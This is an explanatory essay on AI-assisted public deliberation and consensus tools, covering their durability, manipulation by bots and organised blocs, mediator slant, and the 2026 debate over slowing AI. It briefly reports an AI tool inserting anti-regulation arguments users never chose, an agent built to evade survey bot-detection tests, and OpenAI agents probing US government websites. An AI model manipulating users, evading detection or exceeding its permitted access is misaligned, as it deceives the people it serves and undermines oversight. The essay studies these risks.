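Agreement also has to last until somebody acts on it. In the Uber case, almost nine months passed between the public meeting and the government's promise to ratify the points of consensus. The Habermas Machine experiments included no follow-up survey of participants after the sessions.

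Research on other kinds of deliberation and persuasion gives some idea of what to expect:

- **Deliberation without an AI mediator.** In 2019 Fishkin's team brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend called America in One Room. About a year later, participants differed from a control group in how they voted. The team attributed this to a lasting increase in political engagement.
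- **Conversations about conspiracy theories.** Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The reduction was just as large two months later.
- **Conversations about political issues.** Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, also in *Science*, reported in 2025 that roughly 40% of a chatbot's immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month.

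The political conversations are probably the best guide to how long the Habermas Machine's effect lasts, since its participants also discussed public policy and the machine gave them no new evidence to remember. If its average gain of eight points in group agreement faded at the same rate, about three points would be left after a month, equivalent to one person changing sides in every 12 or 13 groups. This is a rough guess, because talking to a chatbot that argues for a position differs from reading a statement that sums up a group's views.

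The effect could also last longer than that, because people who wrote down their reasons, read a summary and criticised it may remember why they changed their minds. It could fade sooner if most of them moved towards the group only because it was in front of them.

A good follow-up would survey a control group that answered the same questions at the start but never deliberated. Opinions on asylum or taxes change with the news, and OpenAI's grantees reported that views changed often even over short periods. Without a control group, researchers could not tell a fading effect from a change in public opinion.

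This weakness is the easiest to fix, although some participants drop out before a follow-up. When researchers asked 767 survey-platform users who had already shared their ChatGPT histories to share their work records too, 425 (55%) agreed. A short questionnaire is less demanding, so more people should respond. Organisers of real decisions could also hold the final vote a month after the deliberation, so that only agreement that had lasted would count.

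### What does a participant gain by exaggerating?

Suppose five residents each write down the speed limit they want on a road, and the council uses the average. Their honest answers are 20, 20, 25, 30 and 40 miles per hour, so the limit would be 27. If the person who wants 40 writes 90 instead, the average rises to 37, much closer to what they want. If the council uses the median, the middle answer, the limit is 25 either way. Nobody can pull the median towards their own preference by exaggerating.

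The median works here because the options lie along a line and everyone prefers limits closer to their own. The options in most political questions can't be ordered this way. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that with three or more options, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, unless the voting rule leaves the result to chance, lets one person decide, or excludes some options in advance. This applies to the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. Changing the social choice rule can make misreporting harder or less rewarding, but it can't remove the incentive in every case.

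Polis is vulnerable to a different tactic, in which an organised bloc poses as a minority. Suppose two opinion groups of 500 people each support a statement by 400 votes to 100, giving it a group-aware consensus score of about 0.64. Then 100 people who have coordinated their votes join the conversation and reject it. Overall support falls only from 80% to 73%. But if the software treats the newcomers as a third group, their estimated agreement rate is 1/102, and the score falls below 0.01.

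The multiplication in Polis's formula protects a real minority from the majority, but it also lets an organised minority veto every popular statement. Under a rule based on the proportional veto core, the 100 newcomers (9% of participants) could block only about 9% of the alternatives. Organisers who keep Polis's formula could at least check whether a statement failed because of one small group that arrived together and voted alike.

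### How many participants are using AI?

These rules all assume that each participant is one person giving their own views. Most of the trials recruited people online, where many now have a chatbot open as they answer, so the views they submit may not be their own.

The most direct evidence comes from Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of the studies they completed. ChatGPT helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate did not detectably rise in more than three years. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

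Other studies give much higher figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites work by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, who found that around a third of Prolific participants in summer 2024 reported using language models to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, although copying a question doesn't prove they used a chatbot to answer it.

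These results are compatible. A third of people may use AI occasionally even if AI affects only one submission in a hundred, since many studies require little more than clicking on answers. The 1% figure could also be too low, because most of the workers used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe.

However, an online deliberation is unlikely to be a typical study, because it takes a long time and asks people to write. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies. In slightly more than half of the AI-assisted submissions, AI content appeared where the study had asked for something personal, such as an attitude or preference.

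AI-assisted answers would also distort a deliberation more than random noise would. Simone Zhang and colleagues found that such answers were more alike and more positive, and hid differences between groups. A system that looks for common ground would find more of it because the same AI had, in effect, helped write several people's answers.

#### Agents that answer alone

Some respondents may be AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they surveyed in person. They kept the five that caught agents and that nearly all of the people passed. One measured typing speed and rhythm, and another used instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

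Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed any of the five checks. On the seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. If respondents fail independently at those rates, a group of five has a 27% chance of including at least one suspect member on Prolific and a 93% chance on MTurk. Some of the suspect members would be real people who had looked up an answer or pasted text.

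Contamination can also bias a result in a particular direction. Respondents who failed the tests rated the ethics of using AI to complete surveys at 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. A public consultation on AI that recruited from a badly contaminated platform would therefore probably make the public look more favourable to AI than it is.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. It escaped detection every time, but it was slow and cost $6.23 per survey when participants earned $1. That protects surveys from people who want the dollar, but much less from somebody who wants to change a policy. Faking 1,500 responses would cost about $9,300, roughly what the Collective Dialogues team paid to recruit the same number of real people. The attacker would still need 1,500 accounts, which the better platforms' enrolment checks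 seem to make difficult to get.

Rotating detection tests so that nobody can prepare for them is a partial fix. Platforms could also track workers across studies, since a few of them account for most of the AI use. Little now discourages workers from using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision in studies that explicitly banned AI, and the researchers who ran those studies paid for all of them.

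### What happens when anyone can take part?

Open consultations have no platform to check accounts. In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about new restrictions on tobacco and vaping and received 118,756 responses. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), summarising research from the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, reports that officials removed 90,835 of the responses (76%) as fraudulent. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* mentions only the "nearly 28,000 responses" that remained.

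Among the genuine responses, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, while nearly all the fraudulent ones opposed them. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%.

Officials caught the fake responses because they were crude. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports that they arrived at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. All but two chose the same answer to the question on disposable vapes. Press reports blame "AI bots", but a simple script could have produced these responses, and the researchers couldn't establish who was responsible. A current language model could give each fake respondent a different history and style, and officials could no longer rely on duplicated text to detect them.

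Not every public consultation is flooded with AI-written comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, through an AI detector, which classified 91% as fully human and two comments as fully AI-written. Most came from companies and advocacy groups on technical questions, so they are weak evidence about subjects that attract mass campaigns.

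Governments are also using AI to read responses. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* that a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 submissions on the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240 plus 22 hours of expert checking. Sorting helps with the volume, but it doesn't show how many people wrote the submissions. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious way to stop floods of submissions is "to just get every citizen to say one thing".

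That would require organisers to know who each participant is, which makes taking part harder for genuine respondents. It would also be risky in a dialogue like the Israeli–Palestinian one, where people spoke freely because they were anonymous. A trusted third party could confirm that each person is real and has joined only once, without telling the organisers or the government who wrote what.

Random selection avoids much of the problem. If organisers draw 500 names and invite those people, nobody can add 90,000 more. An invited person can still ask a chatbot what to write, but that affects only one answer, and it is harder to do in a live conversation, in person or by video. But most of the public can then no longer join, and mass participation is one of the main reasons for using AI in deliberation.

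### Will people join a deliberation run by AI?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found a modest AI penalty in Germany. They described six deliberation tasks, such as summarising contributions, to each person and said that AI would do three, chosen at random, and humans the rest. When told AI would do a task, people were 0.30 points less willing to take part (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality to be 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations).

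The differences between tasks matter more than the average. People were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions, organises arguments or combines opinions, the tasks its supporters most want to give it. They saw little difference between AI and humans for checking facts, a task Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think suits AI less.

The penalty also depended on people's views of AI, and was small or absent among those who saw large benefits or few risks. People who see more risk in AI are less likely to join, so an AI-run deliberation about AI may lose many critics of AI before it starts. Collective Dialogues had three times the national share of AI enthusiasts, although its recruitment from online panels may be enough to explain that.

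Experience may reduce the penalty, since members of Habermas Machine groups rated the machine's statements highly. But Rappler found that participants in its Philippine consultations considered the human-moderated ones more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy. Its AI moderator was a 2023 version of ChatGPT in a text chat room, so newer systems might do better.

Design can reduce this weakness. According to OpenAI, the Collective Dialogues process kept the public's trust by combining AI with human steps, such as experts choosing among AI-written clauses and a final public vote. Some participants in the programme were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when and how organisers used it. Organisers could set quotas for attitudes to AI, as they already do for age and gender, and offer sceptics a group with a human mediator. They could then see whether sceptics in human-run groups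 reach different conclusions, which matters more than whether they enjoy the process.

### Does the mediator's wording change opinions?

Text written by an AI mediator can almost certainly influence people's views. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the text that combined people's opinions seemed to have an effect of its own, since reading the opinions separately didn't bring people closer together. It therefore matters whether the text pushes people in a direction that their own arguments don't support. The builders' test for such bias could not rule out a modest effect.

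Persuasion research raises concerns about how developers train a mediator. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The Habermas Machine's developers rewarded statements that people liked, not statements that persuaded them, but the two probably have a lot in common. Neither reward requires the text to be accurate.

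According to Connor, Polis's developers hoped that AI-written statements would make participants "feel understood", so that common ground would appear faster. They drew on Nonviolent Communication, a method in which a facilitator helps each side acknowledge the other's perspective. Connor worries that many similar, vague statements would make a group seem to agree when its members had agreed on nothing they could act on.

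A mediator's owner may also want a particular answer. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* describes an AI tool that helped people respond to a European Union consultation on tobacco. Ten of the eleven "important aspects" it offered users were arguments against stricter regulation. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. Génération Sans Tabac campaigns against smoking, so it isn't neutral either, but the example shows a risk that bot detection can't address, because real people were submitting some opinions that weren't theirs.

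Participants can catch this kind of addition if they read the final text and can reject it, as members of Habermas Machine groups could. They are less likely to notice a slant when every sentence is true but one side's reasons come first and sound better.

Organisers can measure that slant before they use a system for a real decision. They could have two models from different companies write statements from the same opinions, show each version to a random half of the groups, and compare how far and in which direction members' views moved. If the choice of model changed the outcome, the organisers would know that some of the agreement came from the mediator. They could then show both drafts to every group, or have members of each side edit the text before anyone votes.

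## Could these methods settle choices for humanity as a whole?

The trials so far show that software can help people form a shared judgement, but not that these methods could settle choices for humanity as a whole. For that, the judgement would also have to reach people with the power to act, and those people would have to carry it out even though some of them would lose by it.

### What happens after people agree

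The Uber case went through all three steps. According to a case study that the writer Tom Atlee introduces in *Real-World Examples*, participants formed their judgement on Polis, and the statements with more than 80% support became the agenda of the public meeting. Audrey Tang described this in a 2016 speech, *Closing Keynote #OGPLocal #OGP16*, as giving "agenda setting power" to anyone who could convince a supermajority.

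An agenda doesn't bind people who stay away, though. Tang has said that vTaiwan's legitimacy depended on every domestic stakeholder taking part, so that nobody in the media or parliament could deny there was a consensus. But Uber, as a foreign company, could ignore the process, and at first it did, so the organisers went directly to drivers and passengers. The case study in *Real-World Examples*, which Tang checked, adds that no ministry wanted to raise the subject. This conflicts with the account in which three ministries asked vTaiwan for help. If the case study is right, the consultation did more to prompt the government to act than the other account implies.

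Carrying out the result took longer. In November 2016, more than a year after the meeting, Uber and the government were still in dispute, and Toh (2016), in *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*, reported on the company's appeal to President Tsai Ing-wen. The public had already spent a month discussing much the same question. Uber changed how it operated only after the government raised fines and tightened its rules. No world body has such powers over the United States or China.

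Most of the other trials ended once people had formed a judgement. Nobody in government was waiting for the Habermas Machine's statements, and the one public principle that Anthropic adopted required little of the company. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam studied online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, they warn that such platforms can produce engagement without influence unless institutions commit to act. Tessler and colleagues add that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

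### What a species-level choice would require

The table rates the evidence for seven requirements. "Shown" would mean a trial had met the requirement in full, and "partly shown" means a trial met a smaller or weaker version of it. "Untested" means no trial included what makes the requirement difficult.

| Requirement | Strongest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide reach | The Global Dialogues gathered answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries, all of them online | Partly shown |
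| A fair way to set the question | Recursive Public participants chose priorities, but OpenAI had already written the question they examined in depth | Partly shown |
| Understanding of options nobody has experienced | People at Meta's 2024 forum discussed AI agents, which were new to most people but already existed | Untested |
| Costly trade-offs | Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders backed demands that could cost their own side something, in a vote that committed nobody | Untested |
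| Rival states and firms that gain by defecting | Uber came to the public meeting, but in a country whose government could fine it | Untested |
| Binding force | Taiwan's government undertook to adopt each point of consensus or explain why it couldn't | Partly shown |
| Power to revise over decades, with regard for people not yet born | Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their rules for models within a few years, but no trial has lasted decades or represented future people | Untested |

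None of the seven has been demonstrated. Worldwide reach looks the easiest to improve, since it mostly needs money, translators and a way to include people who are offline.

Small changes in a question's wording can reverse the result, even if each version looks neutral to its author. Suppose 45 out of 100 people want no slowdown in AI development, 30 want to slow all of it, and 25 want to slow only the most powerful general systems. If an organiser asks whether AI development should slow down at all, 55 will probably say yes, but only 30 will if the question is whether all AI development should slow down.

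When a Japanese television programme asked Tang in September 2026 whether it was time to put the brakes on AI, Tang rejected the general question. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that "AI tools" is as broad a term as "means of transport", which covers everything from bicycles to rockets. Tang argued that translation tools should keep accelerating because they are safe and help countries coordinate, while the computing power meant for the least understood systems should go to areas known to be safe. An assembly that could only answer yes or no to slowing AI could not choose this combination.

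Some questions may not suit an assembly at all. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) admires citizens' assemblies but argues that a general commitment to deliberation doesn't settle what role they should have in governing AI, so advocates have to look closely at where assemblies are particularly well suited. A lottery-selected group can reasonably say how much risk is acceptable in return for new medicines, but it has no special ability to estimate that risk, and the experts it would consult on advanced AI disagree widely.

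Tang's interview also gives an example of people choosing badly in good faith. When CFC refrigerants were new, people thought they were safer than the alternatives because they were very unlikely to explode. Scientists discovered only later that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. A well-run citizens' assembly at the time would probably have approved them by a large majority, because nobody yet had the evidence against them. The mistake was recoverable because countries could change course. When a choice can't be reversed, even complete agreement among well-informed people may not be enough.

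People who aren't born yet raise a different problem. Polis and the Habermas Machine both judge a statement by whether participants accept it, and future people can't do that. Organisers could ask a language model to speak for them. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, in the same essay series as Sifry and Maniam, criticise simulations that replace the voices of living citizens. Organisers can at least compare a simulated citizen's answers with a real one's, but they couldn't check a simulated person from 2150 this way, so the simulation would probably reflect its designers' guesses. Organisers could instead appoint living people to argue for future generations and let participants question them, which would at least make the guesses easy to see.

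### The hopeful case

In their 2024 book *Plurality*, Tang and the economist Glen Weyl want technology to help people cooperate across their differences, rather than have a powerful AI system or a few companies decide for them. In the 2026 interview, Tang called humanity's capacity to make shared rules and understand one another "what we can least afford to have destroyed". Supporters of these methods don't claim that one enormous chat could govern the world. On Tang's view, though, tools for finding agreement help defend humanity against irreversible harm, even if they never settle a choice for the whole species.

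Aviv Ovadya, who helped write the Collective Dialogues report, argues in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) that AI-assisted deliberations among people chosen by lottery could make transnational and even global democratic decisions possible, including on international AI agreements. Hélène Landemore has speculated that AI could help large parts of a population take part in a rolling series of mini-publics, so that nearly everyone eventually has a turn.

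Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) combine these ideas by imagining a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. They hope that the world's citizens can "chart a sustainable and deliberative course for A.I. governance". In a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said that global deliberation would need "multiple zooming levels". Assemblies of randomly chosen people, online and in person, would be one of three methods used at the same time. Landemore advised OpenAI's grant programme and Tang helped develop vTaiwan, so they aren't disinterested supporters of the proposal, but they are open about these connections.

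Landemore and colleagues cite the Conference on the Future of Europe, held by the EU in 2021 and 2022, as a precedent. It had a multilingual website, four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, and several national panels. The website had 5 million visitors, and 700,000 people took part in events. The event participants were about 0.16% of the EU's population, and the same share of the world's population would be more than 12 million people.

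The Conference on the Future of Europe is a strong precedent for getting people from many countries to deliberate, but a weaker one for getting governments to act. It ended in May 2022 with 49 proposals, some of which would have required changes to the EU's treaties. Thirteen member governments immediately said they opposed any premature attempt to start changing them. EU members were democracies that already shared a parliament, a court and a budget, while the countries in a global assembly would share none of these.

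A global lottery would also give few seats to some of the countries whose cooperation matters most. In a 1,000-seat assembly where every person on Earth had an equal chance of selection, India and China would have about 350 seats between them, while the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would have about 40. Political equality requires this allocation, but an American government that disliked the assembly's decision could cite its small share of seats as a reason to ignore it.

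Supporters reasonably reply that an assembly should be compared with the current arrangement, in which a few companies and governments decide how quickly to build powerful AI. As Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, "we are doing it without the people we are building it for". Even a non-binding assembly could improve on this by telling decision-makers something they don't know and making it harder for them to claim public support they don't have. This is a good reason to hold such an assembly, but not to expect it to settle the question.

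### "Coherent blended volition"

Tang titled an early blog post about the Uber taxi dispute *Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition*. The phrase "coherent blended volition" comes from a debate about what an extremely powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) began the debate. It proposed, roughly, that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and act where those wishes agree. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, objected on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2010), that a person may have many possible future selves. If Fred could develop in several directions, the AI would have to choose one or average them, and present-day Fred might not recognise any of the results as himself. Goertzel preferred to start from what people actually choose.

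The blended version followed in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). GreaterWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains that a blend combines important parts of different people's views into something new, rather than averaging them, and that everyone whose views go into it must agree that it includes enough of their own contribution. People do this work together, whereas software does it in Yudkowsky's version. The blended version also doesn't assume that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, an assumption that is a weakness of Yudkowsky's version, according to GreaterWrong.

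vTaiwan's result doesn't meet this definition. The organisers required 80% support, so up to one voter in five could reject a statement that went forward. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so nobody approved the whole set as a blend of their views. The phrase fits the meeting afterwards slightly better, since Uber, the taxi companies and the officials each said what they could accept, but the voters weren't at that table.

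The Habermas Machine comes closer to what Goertzel wanted in one respect, since its group statements combine several people's reasons. But Goertzel wanted people to combine the reasons themselves, and here software does it.

The definition's strict condition, that every person accept the blend, also becomes unworkable at the scale of humanity because any one of eight billion people can block it. Lowering the threshold to 80% could leave 1.6 billion people with a result they don't accept. Any real procedure would need a rule for overriding objectors, and nobody can derive that rule from the blend itself.

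### The sceptical case: democracy needs organised power

The most thorough criticism comes from the political scientists Farrell and Han (2025). In *AI and Democratic Publics*, they argue that research on AI and democracy concentrates on randomly chosen citizens reasoning together and neglects the parties, unions, churches and movements through which people gain power. Farrell summarises the complaint in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, where he writes that many people in AI would prefer a democracy that "gets rid of the politics".

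Farrell and Han argue that people usually develop their political interests within groups, not alone before a discussion, and that loyalty to a group makes them willing to accept a compromise that isn't their first choice. In their account, democracy survives because it continues indefinitely, so a party that loses an election gives up power expecting a reasonable chance of winning later. A citizens' assembly that meets for a few weekends and disbands can't make such bargains because it won't be there to keep them. Farrell and Han conclude that deliberation can supplement political competition but can't replace it.

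They describe ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of Muslim centres, mostly white rural groups, churches and childcare providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim groups, Black barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition stayed together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another. In 2023 it helped pass a major package of social legislation in a state where its allies had a one-vote majority in the Senate. A group statement on abortion would have been of little use to ISAIAH, because its members disagreed on the issue and chose to keep working together on other things.

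Tessler and colleagues and Farrell and Han also disagree about the kidney transplant rules in the United States, which both discuss using David Robinson's 2022 book *Voices in the Code*. Doctors, patients and donor families argued for years over which patients an algorithm should favour, and eventually accepted a compromise. Tessler and colleagues praise the result and say the only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who say it took a decade, think the time was part of what made it work, because people with opposed interests kept meeting until they had a sense of common purpose.

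An AI mediator could save years of negotiation if Tessler and colleagues are right, but if Farrell and Han are right, it could produce the wording of a compromise without the relationships that make people stick to it. No trial has compared agreements reached quickly with an AI mediator to agreements negotiated over months. Researchers could do this by following groups of both kinds and seeing which agreements people still keep to after the first unpopular consequence.

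Other sceptics doubt that better information about public opinion would change much. Berliner, in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, accepts that politicians misjudge what people want, but thinks they are unresponsive mainly for structural reasons. Clay Shirky of New York University, in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, doubts that voters have carefully considered preferences to add up. He thinks many of them are telling a politician, "You do it", because they don't want to fight over scarce resources themselves.

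Supporters can answer that organised power has a poor record too. Farrell and Han acknowledge that strong civic groups helped the Nazis rise in Germany, and that they have exaggerated the contrast between their view and the one they criticise. Organised groups also leave out people not yet born and people who are too poor, busy or scattered to organise, whereas a lottery does reach the busy and the scattered.

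Irreversible choices also weaken part of the sceptics' own account. If losers accept defeat because they may win next time, they have much less reason to accept an irreversible defeat. Someone who believes that a new AI system could permanently disempower humanity won't be reassured by another election in four years. Ordinary political competition may therefore be as poorly suited to choices for all of humanity as a citizens' assembly is.

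The two sides agree more on what to do than on theory. Farrell and Han think the Habermas Machine might help organised groups find common purpose. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions but using them in the public discussion around those decisions. A federation of trade unions from 30 countries could use an AI mediator to draft a joint position on AI, then use its own bargaining power to push for it. This seems a more promising use than producing a global consensus that nobody is organised to defend.

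### When agreement isn't what is missing

People often agree on an outcome they all want but fail to bring it about, because each gains by leaving the sacrifice to the others. Two AI companies deciding whether to slow down are an example. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one of the companies, and "rival" refers to the other.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races ahead |
|---|---|---|
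| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races ahead | 5 | 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (4 each) than race together (2 each). But each does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows down and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race. An AI mediator could get them to sincerely sign a statement that slowing down together would be better, and they would still race.

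The 5 might instead be a 3 if the company fears an accident from going ahead alone. In that case, if the company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*p* to it and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is more than two-thirds, so the company races at 50% and slows down at 80%. A tool that showed each company what the other was willing to do could therefore change the outcome. Much of the disagreement about whether consensus tools can help with choices for humanity as a whole is about which of these two situations the world is in.

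Evidence that the rival is keeping its word helps in the second situation, and penalties can turn the first situation into the second. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs, needed countries to agree to it, but it also penalized those that stayed out by restricting trade in these chemicals with them. It let members tighten the limits as the science developed, and every UN member state eventually joined. CFCs were an easier case than AI, since substitutes were becoming available and no country expected CFCs to determine who would be the most powerful.

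Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, made a related point on the panel with Shirky. Some people propose that AI companies promise now to give away part of their profits if they ever grow to around 1% of the world economy. Huang asked what incentive such a company would have to keep the promise. Her organisation helped to produce the public's constitution for Claude, so the objection also comes from someone who has worked with these methods.

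### The 2026 argument over slowing AI

By autumn 2026, companies and governments were openly arguing about whether to slow AI development. This is as close as the field has come to facing a choice for humanity as a whole, and public consultations played little part in it.

Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans thought it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but they agreed little on how or by whom. One survey found that Americans trusted independent experts on this more than the federal government or the AI industry. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that demand for regulation surged in 2026, but that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals.

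None of the large consultations in earlier sections asked people to choose a pace for AI development and weigh its downsides. Engaged California's 2026 survey was about jobs. Recursive Public came closest in 2023, when statements about the pursuit of superintelligence divided participants who agreed on most other priorities. So the best evidence of what the public wanted came from ordinary polls, which don't require respondents to deliberate.

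Companies acted mainly for their own reasons. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic followed the reasoning in the first payoff table even though it takes the dangers seriously.

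In September the same company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation, but Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models that month, in response to a safety failure rather than public opinion. The Associated Press reported that the pause came after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

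The American government took a different view. President Donald Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. On the same day he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI.

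Three rival executives therefore agreed publicly, without a mediator, that the pace was a problem. Altman's matching pledge fits the second version of the payoff table, in which a company becomes more willing to hold back once it sees a rival do so. But a company gives up much less by pledging to admit evaluators than by pledging to stop training. The companies lacked a way to bind competitors that disagreed, in the United States and China, and to check that everyone was complying. Tang also calls for checking, saying in the interview that "what AI is doing has to be verifiable".

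A better consensus tool could still have replaced a general demand for regulation with answers to the questions governments were facing. For example, organisers could have asked representative samples of Americans and Chinese whether they would accept a slowdown if the other country accepted the same limits and inspectors could verify them. If large majorities in both countries had said yes after hearing the arguments, each government would have known that a conditional offer was popular on both sides. The result would have mattered less in China, whose leaders don't face competitive elections, and participants there might not have felt free to answer honestly.

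There was time to do some of this, since seventeen days passed between Amodei's essay and the White House accord, and Collective Dialogues produced each of its policies in about two weeks. A similar process could have given the people drafting the accord a text from the public on whether its commitments should be enforceable. The organisers would have had to make sure that AI enthusiasts weren't over-represented, as they were in Collective Dialogues, and to get somebody in the White House or the companies to promise a reply, as Taiwan's government did before vTaiwan began.
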